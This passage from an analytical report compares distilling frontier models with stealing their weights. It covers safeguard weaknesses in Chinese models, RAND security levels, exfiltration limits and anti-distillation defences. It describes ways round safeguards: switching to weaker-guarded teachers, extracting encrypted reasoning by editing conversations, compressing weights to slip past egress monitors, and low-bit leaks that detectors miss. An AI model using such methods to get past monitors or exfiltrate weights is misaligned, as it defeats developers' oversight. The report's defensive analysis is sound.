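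These results show weak safeguards in models whose developers have been accused of distillation, but they don't show that distillation weakened those safeguards. Showing that would require training the same student model with and without the teacher's replies, and giving both versions the same safety training. Nobody has published that comparison. The government assessments of GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 don't discuss distillation.

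CAISI tested the closed US models with their filters on, as the public gets them, and GLM-5.2 without added filters, as someone running a private copy would use it. GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions much more often. This helps show what users can obtain, but part of the difference may come from the missing filters rather than the model's training.

Differences among the Chinese models suggest that a distilled model's safeguards depend a good deal on its developer's choices, and not on distillation alone. GLM-5.2 answered fewer of the sensitive biology questions than the other Chinese models CAISI tested, although Zhipu also allegedly distilled Claude. Artificial Analysis found that Alibaba's Qwen models refused some questions on safety grounds while Kimi K3.1 Pro refused none, although Alibaba allegedly ran the largest distillation campaign.

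Those choices have also changed quickly. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Alibaba, Tencent and Moonshot reduced the offensive cyber skills of their latest models, and that Alibaba withheld the weights of its newest flagship Qwen model. China's commerce ministry had just proposed to ban exports of AI tools that can attack critical infrastructure. These decisions did not require the companies to stop distilling.

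### Hacking skill from ordinary programming data

Removing dangerous material from the training data may not be enough, as Moonshot's work on Kimi K3.1 Pro shows. According to Colville, Moonshot took out dangerous cyber-related data, which lowered the model's cyber score by 9.5 percentage points. The model still scored 81 on Moonshot's internal benchmark, compared with 33 for its predecessor. Moonshot concluded that better general coding data had also improved the model's hacking skill.

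This is one company's account of its own test, and Moonshot may have produced the better data without any teacher. Still, the result makes Anthropic's unpublished finding more plausible. Someone who understands how a program works can more easily find its flaws, and the same seems true of models. A laboratory that distils only ordinary programming could therefore produce a student that is good at hacking, even if the teacher refused every question about hacking.

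Once the laboratory releases the weights, the student's remaining refusals offer limited protection, because anyone with the weights can remove the refusals. CAISI tried to get past GLM-5.2's refusals only with prompts, so it treats its results as a lower bound on how easily someone could misuse the model.

### One skill on a small budget

A malicious user who wants a single skill would pay about $2,000 for 10,000 exchanges with 10,000 output tokens each, at $20 per million tokens. The total number of exchanges Anthropic reported for Alibaba is 15,000 times larger, so a provider that looks mainly for heavy traffic could easily miss a project of this size.

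The s1 project trained a reasoning model on only 1,000 examples, and narrow training on 6,000 examples closed most of LLaMA's gap with ChatGPT in factual recall. Both projects taught harmless skills, which the teacher model did not refuse to demonstrate. For a dangerous skill, the teacher's refusals should be the main obstacle. *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs* (Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues, 2026) provides the best public evidence on how well those refusals work.

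Replies that a frontier model's safeguards allow can still help to build a harmful capability into an open-weight model. In one study, which tested a single hazardous field, fine-tuning on such replies closed about 40% of the gap between the open model and a frontier model without restrictions.

Most of the gap remains. But the gain grew with the teacher's strength and the amount of data, so the same safeguards may protect less as frontier models improve. A filter that judges each reply separately can approve every reply and still not prevent the harm from training on all of them together.

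Four of the six researchers worked at Anthropic, so the study doesn't independently confirm Anthropic's later claims. But it is also unflattering to the company, which relies on filters of this kind.

### Zhipu's search for a teacher

Zhipu directly requested a capability that safeguards restrict when it tried to collect solutions to hacking exercises from Claude Fable. Anthropic says that Zhipu's researchers had built the exercises from public records of software flaws. The researchers gave up on Fable and switched to Claude Opus 4.6, an older model, and another US company's leading model because they judged that both had weaker safeguards.

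The other company's model supplied the solutions, and Opus 4.6 mostly graded them. This makes sense because CAISI had found GLM-5.2 about as good at hacking as Opus 4.6. Zhipu would have had little to gain from copying Opus 4.6, but could still use it to sort good solutions from bad.

Fable's safeguards kept Zhipu from using Fable, but Zhipu still got the solutions elsewhere. A distiller can choose the model with the weakest safeguards among those good enough to teach the skill, so stronger safeguards at one provider may do little more than send the distiller to a competitor or to the provider's own older models.

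Anthropic doesn't say how many solutions Zhipu collected or what they added to GLM-5.3, so how much Zhipu gained is unknown. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Zhipu specifically trained the model in this area, which could explain the improvement without a teacher. The collected solutions could have been part of that training, though. Axios also reports that Zhipu held back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safety controls.

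Those controls seem to have achieved little. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, by Anthropic researchers Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), reports that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests but failed against Claude. Anthropic competes with Zhipu and accuses it of distillation, so these results deserve some caution, but Irregular's finding that GLM-5.3 refused no offensive task is consistent with them.

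### Models open only to selected users

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 and gave access only to selected organisations because of the model's hacking skill. It says it has seen no attempts to distil either Mythos Preview or the later Mythos 5. But in August Zhipu released the weights of GLM-5.3, which was close to Mythos by Anthropic's own measure. GLM-5.3 produced working attacks in 12% of attempts, compared with 14% for Mythos, according to The Straits Times. The same article gives NIST's estimate that GLM-5.3 was about four months behind the leading US systems, which is consistent with the April and August dates.

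If nobody distilled Mythos, Zhipu reached this level with other teachers, its own training or both. Restricting a model can therefore deny distillers the best teacher without stopping them from reaching a similar level later. Defenders can still use the months in between. Fasano and colleagues say that the selected organisations used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. UK AISI also treats the lag of open-weight models as time for defenders to act before such skills are available without the same safeguards.

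A provider can also sell a model to everyone but reserve its most dangerous functions for selected users. This probably protects less against distillation than restricting the whole model, because ordinary customers can still collect the public version's replies on programming or science. Both Moonshot's experience and the study by Kaunismaa and colleagues suggest that replies outside the forbidden subject can improve a student model's performance on that subject. If the whole model is restricted, outsiders have no replies to collect unless a selected user leaks them.

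Another reason Anthropic favours trusted-user programmes in biology is that a filter can't reliably distinguish users who want to make medicines from those who want to make toxic agents. Researchers linked to state institutions used Claude for work that could lead to either. Checking who the users are helps with that problem, but it does much less to stop a distiller who never asks for anything suspicious.

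### Would a distilled capability lead to real harm?

A small open-weight model can hold only so much skill, however good the teacher's replies are, which may partly explain the 60% of the gap that Kaunismaa and colleagues could not close. But malicious users can switch to a stronger base model. When UK AISI and CAISI ran ExploitBench, a set of exploit-building tasks, Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2, released a month earlier, scored 24%. GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro came out within four months of K3. Each release gives malicious users a stronger starting point and less need to distil.

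Criminals and spies have other sources of help. Most of the attackers in Anthropic's September report used Claude. Others use open-weight models without modifying them. Ding and Anderson cite a finding by the security company CrowdStrike that hackers used a DeepSeek model in attacks on organisations in 14 countries. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House select committee on China, cites break-ins at several large South Korean banks in which, according to public reports, the attacker used a hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model.

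The committee presents the South Korean case as a warning about Chinese AI, and its Republican leadership has argued for tougher measures against it. Neither case shows that the attackers relied on anything DeepSeek had learned from an American model. Nobody knows what the same attackers could have done with a DeepSeek model trained without replies from American models, so distillation's share of the harm is unknown.

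A better test score also does not mean that a model can carry out a real attack. Kimi K3 completed the 32-step simulated attack in one of ten attempts, but UK AISI and CAISI note that the simulated network had no active defenders, no penalty for setting off alarms, and a way through that was put there deliberately. On ExploitBench, K3 never gained the ability to run any code it chose on the target, which is the most serious outcome, while the most capable models did so in an average of 20 of 41 tasks.

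This objection is stronger in biology or chemistry, where a person would still need materials, equipment and practical skill. In hacking, the model can carry out many of the steps itself, and an attacker can run it again after a failure. If K3's rate of one in ten held for independent attempts on similar networks, ten attempts would produce at least one success about 65% of the time. The rate would be lower against a well-defended network, and a failed attempt might alert the defenders.

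## How does distilling a model differ from stealing its weights?

An attacker could copy the frontier model's weights instead of training a student model. The standard threat model for such theft comes from *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the US research organisation RAND that draws on interviews with more than 30 experts.

### RAND's attackers and security levels

RAND ranks attackers on a single scale that combines their funding, skills, staff, infrastructure and existing access. The scale has five "operational capacity" categories, OC1 to OC5, and each category has all the abilities of those below it. Each also has a matching security level, SL1 to SL5, that describes the protection a developer would need against it.

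| Attacker | Examples | Level needed | Independent layers of security |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateurs | Hobbyist hackers; untargeted mass attacks | SL1 | None specified |
| OC2: professional opportunists | Individual professional hackers; capable groups on low-priority targets | SL2 | None specified |
| OC3: crime syndicates and insiders | Well-known criminal groups, terrorist organisations, disgruntled employees, industrial spies | SL3 | 2 |
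| OC4: standard operations by leading cyber institutions | State-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies, in operations that the top states can run over 100 times a year | SL4 | 4 |
| OC5: top-priority operations by the most capable institutions | The handful of operations that the strongest states put first | SL5 | 8 |

RAND judged in 2024 that no developer could yet achieve SL5. Its experts largely agreed on what SL1 and SL2 require but not on what SL4 and SL5 require. Some thought SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought nothing would seriously hinder an OC5 operation.

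RAND lists 38 attack routes of nine types: running unauthorised code, compromising credentials, undermining access controls, bypassing the security system, attacks specific to AI, access to protected data or networks, physical entry, attacks through suppliers, and recruiting or pressuring people. Two of the AI-specific routes, model extraction and distillation, use the model's replies. Model extraction is calculating the weights from the replies, as Carlini and colleagues did for the last layer of two OpenAI models. RAND includes distillation because the student model can reproduce much of what the original does.

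RAND points out that protecting against one type of attack doesn't make up for being open to another. A developer could secure its weights at SL5, RAND's highest security level, and someone could still copy part of the model's ability through ordinary customer accounts.

### Later standards and current security

In March 2026 the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group whose contributors include security staff from AI companies, published a draft standard for the highest level on RAND's scale. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) describes the OC5 attacker as the equivalent of 1,000 experts working for years, with up to $1 billion and a state's infrastructure. Its list of critical assets includes a model's outputs as well as its weights, because an attacker could use the outputs for distillation.

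RAND has since applied the same approach to the techniques and design knowledge behind AI models. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) lists 44 attack routes and defines five further security levels for this knowledge.

Public evidence about the developers' current security is thin. OpenAI's chief information security officer and Anthropic's deputy chief contributed to the SL5 draft, but the Task Force is aiming for 2028 or 2029, so their involvement doesn't mean either company claims to have reached that level. One publicly known measure is that Anthropic limits outgoing data to make weight theft harder, according to *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025).

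### Why hacking skill doesn't rank distillers

RAND's scale helps a developer judge who could break into its systems, but it is a poor guide to who could distil its model. Suppose an intelligence agency has 500 skilled hackers but no AI staff, while a laboratory has 1,000 chips, a good base model and nobody who can break into a network. The agency might belong in OC4 and the laboratory in OC1, but the laboratory would be better placed to distil a model. It could start training as soon as it had the model's replies, while the agency would first need a base model, suitable prompts and people who know how to train on the data.

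RAND's OC3 category groups criminal syndicates with disgruntled employees because defending against either takes a similar investment. But an employee who can read a model's hidden reasoning traces may be an excellent source of training data for distillation, while a syndicate with stolen accounts gets only the summaries of those traces that any customer gets.

Detection also does less harm to a distiller than to a thief. A thief detected halfway through has usually failed, whereas a barred laboratory expects to lose accounts and carries on with new ones. Just Security reports that when Anthropic banned accounts, new ones replaced them within hours. Money for new accounts and tolerance of bans therefore matter more to a distiller than skill at hiding.

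One of RAND's SL3 measures limits how many requests a customer can make with the same credentials. This would slow down a distiller with one account. But the 16 million exchanges that Anthropic reported in February came from about 24,000 accounts, an average of about 670 each. A limit low enough to affect those accounts would also affect many legitimate customers.

RAND's Nevo warns in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that AI models will increasingly help less-resourced attackers. If models take over skilled hacking work, a laboratory with a good cyber model could attempt weight thefts that once required an intelligence agency.

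### The two threats compared

| | Weight theft | Distillation |
|---|---|---|
| Access needed | A way into the developer's systems, or an insider | A customer account, a reseller or bought logs |
| What the attacker obtains | A copy of the model with all its abilities | A student that approximates the skills the prompts covered |
| Does one success suffice? | Yes, but an incomplete copy is worth far less | No, the student improves with further batches of replies |
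| Computing power needed afterwards | Enough to run a very large model | Enough to train a student and run it |
| How fast the gain goes out of date | The copy stays as it was on the day of the theft | The student falls behind when collection ends, but a distiller can move on to each new model |
| Detectability | Possibly unnoticed for years | In the provider's logs, but mixed with ordinary requests |
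| Reversibility | None once the copy has left | None for replies already collected, but the provider can cut off future ones |
| Reach to unreleased models | Yes | Only through an insider or a selected user |

A thief who has the weights can read the model's full reasoning, see every token probability and send unlimited requests without an account. The developer's filters and account rules no longer apply, and the thief can train away any remaining refusals. RAND says the thief needs only two other things: the model's architecture, which might be clear from the structure of the weights, and the computing power to run the model. A 1-terabyte model would fit in the combined memory of 16 H100 chips, the number the s1 researchers used to train their student.

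Distillation captures less of a model than stealing its weights does, but the distiller benefits gradually. If a provider cuts off a distiller who has collected 60% of a planned 16 million exchanges, the distiller can still train on those 9.6 million. A thief who has copied 60% of the weights may have nothing that works, though RAND calls the value of a partial copy an important open question.

Stealing a model and distilling one both give a short-lived gain unless they are repeated. At the recent pace of American progress, someone who stole the leading model and did nothing more would be about as far behind after four months as Kimi K3 was in mid-2026. To catch up again, the thief would need another theft or continued access to the developer's network, while a distiller only has to send its requests to the newest model, as MiniMax allegedly did.

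Providers are more likely to notice distillation than weight theft, because every distillation request passes through their systems. RAND reports that most advanced intrusions go undiscovered for years, so the lack of a publicly confirmed theft by a state is weak evidence that none has happened. RAND knew of one leak, arguably two, of a model that was among the most capable of its time. It cites press reports about models from Meta and Mistral. In both cases the leaked weights stayed in circulation.

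### Terabytes of weights and terabytes of text

A model with a trillion parameters takes up 1 terabyte at one byte per parameter. The 160 billion tokens that the hypothetical laboratory bought take up about 0.64 terabytes, at four characters per token and one byte per character. The two amounts are similar, but the product normally sends text to customers, whereas the weights should never leave the developer's systems.

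Because of this difference, a limit on outgoing data can slow the theft of weights, but it can't slow distillation unless the provider sends its customers less. Suppose a provider sends its customers 100 billion tokens a day, or 400 gigabytes of text, and sets the daily limit at 410 gigabytes. A thief who uses all the spare capacity moves 10 gigabytes a day and needs 100 days to move a terabyte. The distiller collects its 0.64 terabytes over three months at about 7 gigabytes a day, which are already part of the 400.

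*Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) models a theft of this kind with a fixed chance of detection each day. At 2% a day, a thief who needs 100 days has a 13% chance of finishing undetected.

But a thief could compress the weights to well under a terabyte. Brown and colleagues compressed a model with 1.5 billion parameters to 1.15 bits per parameter, then trained it on about a billion tokens to repair the damage. Its accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell by only 1.6%. At the same compression, a trillion parameters would take up about 144 gigabytes. The thief would need 14 days, and the chance of finishing unnoticed would rise to 75%.

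Brown and colleagues tested the abilities of small models only. For a 70-billion-parameter model, they measured how closely the compressed weights matched the originals, and found that it might compress even further. A thief who compresses the weights this much no longer has an exact copy and needs to do some training afterwards, so the resulting model is slightly more like a distilled one. It should still be much closer to the original than a distilled model would be. Brown and colleagues note that distilled models typically perform significantly worse than their teachers.

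RAND's experts disagreed strongly about limits on outgoing data. Some considered them one of the best protections against theft, while others thought they would fail and badly disrupt legitimate use. Thiergart and colleagues go further than a software limit. They want the hardware around the weights to physically restrict outgoing data, and larger transfers to travel on encrypted storage devices. They acknowledge that this could make it impossible to train one model across several distant sites.

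Other defences against theft also have little effect on distillation. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* recommends letting a message leave the server only if it answers a request, but a distiller always sends a request. Another defence checks whether the model would really have produced each reply, because a thief may try to hide other data in it. A distiller wants the model's genuine replies, which pass this check.

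Such checks have limits even against theft, because the server still has to send replies. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (2026) found that some leaks of a few hundredths of a bit per token went undetected for at least 250 replies. At 0.03 bits per token, a thief would need about 38 trillion tokens to move even the compressed 144 gigabytes, which is more than the provider in the example sends in a year. A password or an encryption key is much smaller, so it could leak much sooner.

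### Insiders and other mixed cases

An insider could copy a file of the model's full reasoning traces instead of stealing the weights or sending requests like a customer. A file of 100,000 traces, each 10,000 tokens long, takes up about 4 gigabytes and would fit on a phone. A limit designed to stop a terabyte of weights from leaving might not stop a file that small, even though it would hold 100 times as many traces as the s1 project used.

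Token probabilities can take up far more space than weights. If the model's vocabulary has 100,000 tokens and each probability takes two bytes, storing every probability for those same billion tokens takes 200 terabytes. An insider would have to keep only the most likely candidates at each point. Han, Wu and Huang's experiments suggest that a distiller might lose little by doing this, because their student models learned well from the order of the candidates alone.

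RAND left training data out of its 2024 framework partly because developers collect much of it from public sources or buy it from suppliers. That reason doesn't apply to the worked solutions, graded answers and practice tasks that a developer makes itself. A rival could train on these directly, without a teacher model, so taking them would be data theft rather than distillation.

Some knowledge can leak without anyone copying a file. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that a few lines of code, a short conversation or a glimpse of a screen can reveal an important technique. A former employee who remembers which kinds of examples helped a model most could save a distiller many failed experiments.

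Security experts therefore worry about insiders more than the order of RAND's scale might suggest. They agreed that insiders are a significant risk, but disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights. Some argued that weights can't be secure unless that number falls to the low tens. Even if access to the weights were restricted, an employee with access to stored reasoning traces could still read them unless the developer restricted those too.

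**A thief may also distil the stolen model.** A trillion-parameter model is expensive to run, and a smaller student might be enough for most of the thief's purposes. In Libon and colleagues' terms, the thief has a query budget (Q) limited only by computing power and a complete interface profile (P). RAND estimated in 2024 that running GPT-4 cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens. At that price, producing 160 billion tokens would cost at most $800,000, compared with $3.2 million from a provider charging $20 per million tokens.

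Distilling the stolen model would also make the theft harder to prove. Brown and colleagues recommend forensic watermarks, hidden patterns in the weights that a developer could later use to recognise its model. They found these cheap and reasonably robust to changes in the stolen copy. A student model has its own weights, so a watermark in the original's weights would not identify it. The developer would then need other evidence, such as logs of the intrusion.

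A hacker could also get the data for ordinary distillation by copying a customer's stored conversations with the model. RAND's scale would then help to predict who could break in, but not who could train a good student model on those conversations.

### What the law can do about each

Weights fit the usual idea of a trade secret well because they are valuable, the developer keeps them secret, and customers never receive them. Breaking into a network to copy them is also a computer crime. The law on distillation is much less settled.

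A distiller who opens an account agrees to the provider's terms, so training a rival model on the model's replies can breach that contract. However, a lawsuit is little threat to a laboratory in China that uses false names. Someone who buys logs of those replies may never have agreed to the terms.

According to Just Security, prosecutors could argue that fraudulent accounts got around the provider's restrictions, violating the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against unauthorised access to computers. In the publication's view, this charge may fit the reported campaigns better than a trade secrets charge. It would be harder to use against a customer who registers honestly and then breaks a rule about how the replies may be used.

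For a trade secrets charge, prosecutors would have to show that the model's replies are trade secrets, which Just Security calls a novel question. The provider sends replies to anyone who pays, so it is hard to call any single reply secret. The argument is stronger for hidden reasoning, which the provider deliberately withholds. Prosecutors could also argue that millions of replies together reveal something secret about the model, even though no single reply does. A copyright claim is also uncertain, because US law requires a human author and the model wrote the replies.

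Even a clear law would be difficult to enforce, since a US court can't easily try a defendant who stays in China.

### The case of Linwei Ding

The best-known criminal case about stolen AI technology concerns confidential files about hardware and software, not model weights or distillation. Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, copied the files to a personal account between May 2022 and May 2023. According to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*, they described Google's AI chips, its networking equipment and the software that joins thousands of chips into a supercomputer. US prosecutors charged him in 2024 and said a year later that he had copied more than 1,000 files.

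In 2023 Ding also founded a company in China, Zhisuan. One of its documents said that it had experience with Google's computing platform and only had to "replicate and upgrade it", according to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*. While he was in China promoting the company, he had an intern scan his Google badge so that he would seem to be at the office.

In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade secret theft. In August the judge, Vince Chhabria, threw out the espionage convictions. He found too little evidence that Ding, while taking the files, knew or intended that this would benefit the Chinese government. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026) quotes Chhabria as saying that nothing at the trial linked Ding's colleagues in China to the government.

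The trade secrets convictions stood. Each carries up to ten years in prison, according to The Standard's *Ex Google engineers conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*. On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to a year less one day, more than the zero to six months that the sentencing guidelines recommended. Chhabria also ordered Ding to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution, according to Miller (2026) in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*. Ding is appealing his conviction, and the Justice Department is appealing the dismissal of the espionage charges.

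On 19 October 2026 the State Department imposed sanctions on five companies tied to him: Zhisuan, MiraclePlus, a start-up programme that had invested in Zhisuan, and three companies linked to MiraclePlus. It accused Zhisuan of knowingly taking part in or benefiting from "significant theft of trade secrets", according to Associated Press' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026). China's commerce ministry objected and promised "necessary measures".

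That accusation follows the wording of the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act of 2022. The government first used the act in February 2026, against a Russian broker of hacking tools and its associates, as National Law Review's *What Every Multinational Should Know About… The First Use of Economic Sanctions* explains. The act lets the government punish a foreign company without a trial, but only for theft of trade secrets, so using it against a distiller would raise the same unsettled question of whether a model's replies are secret.

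Ding's case therefore gives developers only limited reassurance. Prosecutors had the files, an employee who lived in the US and a company that advertised its knowledge of Google's systems, but he still received less than a year. The espionage charges failed because prosecutors couldn't prove the Chinese government's part, and they would face the same difficulty with a distillation campaign. Someone who steals weights for a foreign state and leaves the country before anyone notices may never be tried.

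### When an attacker would choose each

The choice between stealing a model's weights and distilling it depends on what the attacker can already do. In an invented example, an attempt to steal the weights costs $50 million and has a 10% chance of yielding a copy worth $1 billion to the attacker. The expected gain after costs is $50 million. Distillation costs $4.5 million and has a 90% chance of producing a student model worth $50 million. Its expected gain after costs is $40.5 million, for less than a tenth of the outlay.

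Theft would be worth more to an attacker with a good intelligence service. RAND notes that states build hacking tools once and use them many times, so each further operation costs much less. If the attempt costs $10 million, the expected gain rises to $90 million. A laboratory with no hackers and a 1% chance of success would spend $50 million on the same theft for an expected return of $10 million.

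These figures leave out the risk of punishment, which gives a company another reason to prefer distillation to theft. A laboratory caught distilling can say, as China's commerce ministry has, that everyone does it. It couldn't use that defence if investigators found an American model's weights on its servers. A large company with foreign customers has more to lose from that discovery than an intelligence agency does.

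Most rival laboratories would therefore choose to distil as long as they can get the model's replies and train on them. A state would have good reason to try theft when it wants a complete model, a capability that safeguards block, or a model that nobody outside the developer can use. It could do both, letting companies distil the public models while its agencies try to steal one or two others.

If providers made distillation much harder, a few well-resourced attackers would have more reason to try to steal the weights, though hobbyists and small firms would lack the means to do so. Developers' plans could have the same effect. Thiergart and colleagues expect frontier models to produce more of their value by automating research inside the company than through sales to customers. Outsiders cannot query a model that the developer uses only internally, so an attacker would need an insider or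 a way into the network to get it.

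## Which defences work against which distiller?

A provider that sells access to a model can't stop customers from keeping the replies, but it can limit how many they get and how much a student model learns from each one. In Libon and colleagues' terms, account rules cut the query budget, and hiding the model's reasoning narrows the interface profile. Altering the replies changes neither, but makes them less useful as training data. Watermarks only help to prove afterwards where the data came from.

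### Account checks, limits and detection

Identity checks make accounts more expensive. The hypothetical laboratory in the cost estimate spent $240,000 of its roughly $4.5 million total on 24,000 accounts. If stricter checks raised the price of an account from $10 to $100, the total would rise to about $6.6 million, which a large laboratory could probably still pay.

Banning accounts quickly could raise a distiller's costs. At the peak of the campaign that Anthropic attributes to Alibaba, each account sent about 850 requests a day. An account closed after two hours would have sent about 70, so a $10 account would add 14 cents to the cost of each exchange. Collecting 16 million exchanges this way would take more than 225,000 accounts, and the distiller might not have enough believable identities to open them all, even if it could afford to.

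To ban accounts that quickly, the provider has to recognise the campaign, which it can rarely do from a single request. According to Semafor, OpenAI uses machine learning and human reviewers to look for users who score the model's responses, try to extract its reasoning or generate large amounts of synthetic data. Help Net Security reports that the September 2026 advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI lists further signs, including new subscriptions that quickly reach their maximum usage, an odd balance between subscription and API use, and sudden changes in identifying metadata across a pool of accounts. Distillers can make these patterns harder to detect. Anthropic found Moonshot's campaign harder to recognise as one operation because Moonshot used several types of account.

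The agencies also want providers, cloud companies and API platforms to share network addresses, query volumes and timing patterns, so that they can detect a campaign spread over several services. This should help against large campaigns, but it would do little against the invented start-up, whose 40,000 requests look like any busy customer's, or a malicious user who needs only 10,000 exchanges on one subject.

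### Hiding the reasoning

Bo Jiang's *DistillGuard* measured what a provider gains by withholding or changing parts of its replies. Jiang trained a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters on 10,000 replies from a larger Qwen3 model, then repeated the training with each of nine defences. Some defences reworded the replies, some replaced a share of them with wrong answers, and others cut material. The table shows the strongest version of each type.

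| Defence | Student's maths score | Student's programming score | Fall in the teacher's own maths score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8 | 91.5 | – |
| Heaviest rewording | 69.4 | 90.2 | 8% |
| Wrong answers in 30% of replies | 66.6 | 93.9 | 24% |
| Replies cut off at 512 tokens | 64.4 | 93.3 | 13% |
| Reasoning removed | 31.4 | 93.9 | 84% |

Removing the reasoning was the only defence that did much harm to the student, and it did so only in mathematics. Jiang suggests that this defence works less well on code because a finished program already contains the logic of its solution. That matters for the reported campaigns because many of them targeted programming skill.

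The last column shows how much worse the teacher performs for honest users. Removing the teacher's reasoning lowered its maths score from 78.4% to 12.6%. Deleting the working from a finished reply shouldn't change the answer, so the procedure may have deleted or garbled many answers too. If so, the student's poor score is partly due to bad data, not just missing reasoning.

Commercial providers use a milder version that protects less, in which customers still get a full answer and often a summary of the reasoning. Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov recovered much of the lost value by rebuilding the reasoning traces. *The Distillation Game* (Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) found that student models gained some ability from commercial models' summaries without any rebuilding.

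Distillers have also tried to extract the hidden reasoning itself. Claude's API returns it in encrypted blocks, which the customer's software sends back with the next request. According to Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, distillers often got Claude to reveal the contents by altering the earlier conversation. Newer Claude models reject a request if that conversation has changed, unless the customer agrees to drop the reasoning. This rule covers every account on Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, but on the other four models it covers only accounts opened since 31 August 2026, where Anthropic sees the most distillation.

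Four models also ignore reasoning blocks that an unrelated account created, which makes it harder for distillers to continue saved conversations after a ban. Honest developers may also have to rewrite software that shortens long conversations or changes tools midway, and dropping the reasoning can make Claude use many more tokens.

### Replies altered to spoil training

Antidistillation sampling, the defence that Libon and colleagues tested, changes the teacher's choice of words while it writes. The provider can't know which student a distiller will train, so it uses a small stand-in model to estimate how much each possible continuation would help a student. The teacher then favours continuations that help less. Write q for the teacher's usual probability of giving reply y to prompt x, and v for the reply's value to a student. In Allouah and colleagues' formulation, the altered probability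 is

$$q'(y \mid x) \propto q(y \mid x)\,e^{-\lambda v(x,y)}$$

The provider sets the strength λ. If two replies are equally likely and have usefulness values of 1 and 0, a λ of 1 cuts the more useful reply's probability from 50% to 27%. A higher λ spoils more of the training data but also makes the teacher's answers worse.

Libon and colleagues used the same set-up as the defence's inventors, with 5,231 primary-school maths problems, a teacher with 7 billion parameters and a student with 3 billion. There, the defence had cut the student's accuracy by about 40%, but it had also cut the teacher's by 20%. Libon and colleagues then relaxed the assumptions about the distiller one at a time.

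| What the distiller can do | Result |
|---|---|
| Ask once per problem and train on the replies as they come | Student loses about 40% of its accuracy |
| Clean up the replies on its own machine | Student recovers much of the loss, and gains from distillation at all five strengths tested |
| Also send at least twice as many requests | Almost full recovery at the three mildest strengths |
| Send as many requests as an honest user would need for correct answers | Almost full recovery at the higher strengths |
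| Also choose how each reply begins | About 5 percentage points more, and almost full recovery at all five strengths with enough requests |

The fourth row shows why a provider can't easily fix the problem with a stricter limit on requests. If the altered teacher answers 70% of problems correctly, an honest customer who retries until the answer is right needs about 1.4 requests per problem on average. A limit that prevented a distiller from making those extra requests would also prevent the customer from making them.

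The test covered one defence and used small models and problems whose answers the distiller could check. A distiller collecting essays or legal advice couldn't tell which replies to ask for again, so the defence might work better in that case.

Allouah and colleagues gave the distiller no extra requests at all. Their "adaptive" student simply gave more weight in training to the replies that seemed most useful. They also proposed a cheaper defence, called Product-of-Experts, which mixes the teacher's probabilities with those of a small model, s:

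$$q'(y \mid x) \propto q(y \mid x)^{1-\gamma}\,s(y \mid x)^{\gamma}$$

If the teacher gives two words probabilities of 80% and 20%, the small model gives them 20% and 80%, and γ is 0.5, the mixture gives each word 50%. The defence thus holds back the choices that the teacher makes confidently and the small model wouldn't, since these probably carry the most to learn. These are the results on GSM8K, the collection that Libon and colleagues' problems came from:

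| Defence | Teacher's accuracy | Student that weights all replies equally | Adaptive student | Time to write replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87% | 57% | 57% | 1.0× |
| Antidistillation sampling | 82% | 34% | 52% | 2.9× |
| Product-of-Experts | 82% | 39% | 49% | 1.6× |

Against the adaptive student, antidistillation sampling lowered both the student's and the teacher's accuracy by 5 points and nearly tripled reply time. Product-of-Experts did slightly better and left the reasoning easier to check. On a harder set of problems, both defences at first cut the student's accuracy from 15% to 9%, but the adaptive student reached 13%. Allouah and colleagues treat these figures as a minimum for what a distiller could achieve, because it could also choose its prompts or send more requests.

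Designers of newer defences have responded to some of this criticism. *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (2026) accepts that a defence can't be judged by the teacher's accuracy alone, since the teacher's reasoning may become unreadable while its answers stay right. It therefore aims to keep the reasoning fluent. *Antidistillation is Cheap* (2026) describes a defence that mixes writing styles within the traces, and tests it against distillers who try to clean them. In one test, an older paraphrasing program failed to undo the damage to the student. The other used a modern language model as the rewriter, but assumed that the distiller didn't know which styles the provider had used. Neither test gave the distiller extra requests or let it favour the most useful replies.

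The agencies' advisory also suggests making a model's outputs stylistically inconsistent and varying the reasoning that leads to the same correct answer. The evidence for this is mixed, since rewording had no effect in *DistillGuard*. The two papers used different methods and models, and *DistillGuard*'s teacher and student came from the same family, which may have made distillation easier. The advisory's other suggestion is differential privacy, which adds controlled noise to a model's outputs so that they reveal less. *DistillGuard* calls the amount of noise needed for written text impractically large.

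### Watermarks and fingerprints

A watermark is a statistical pattern in a model's choice of words. In a simple made-up example, a secret rule divides the vocabulary into two halves, and the teacher picks tokens from the first half slightly more often. Ordinary text takes about 5,000 of every 10,000 tokens from that half. If 5,200 of 10,000 tokens in a student's text come from it, the excess is four standard deviations, which would happen by chance about once in 30,000 tests. The provider would then have good reason to think the student had learned from watermarked text.

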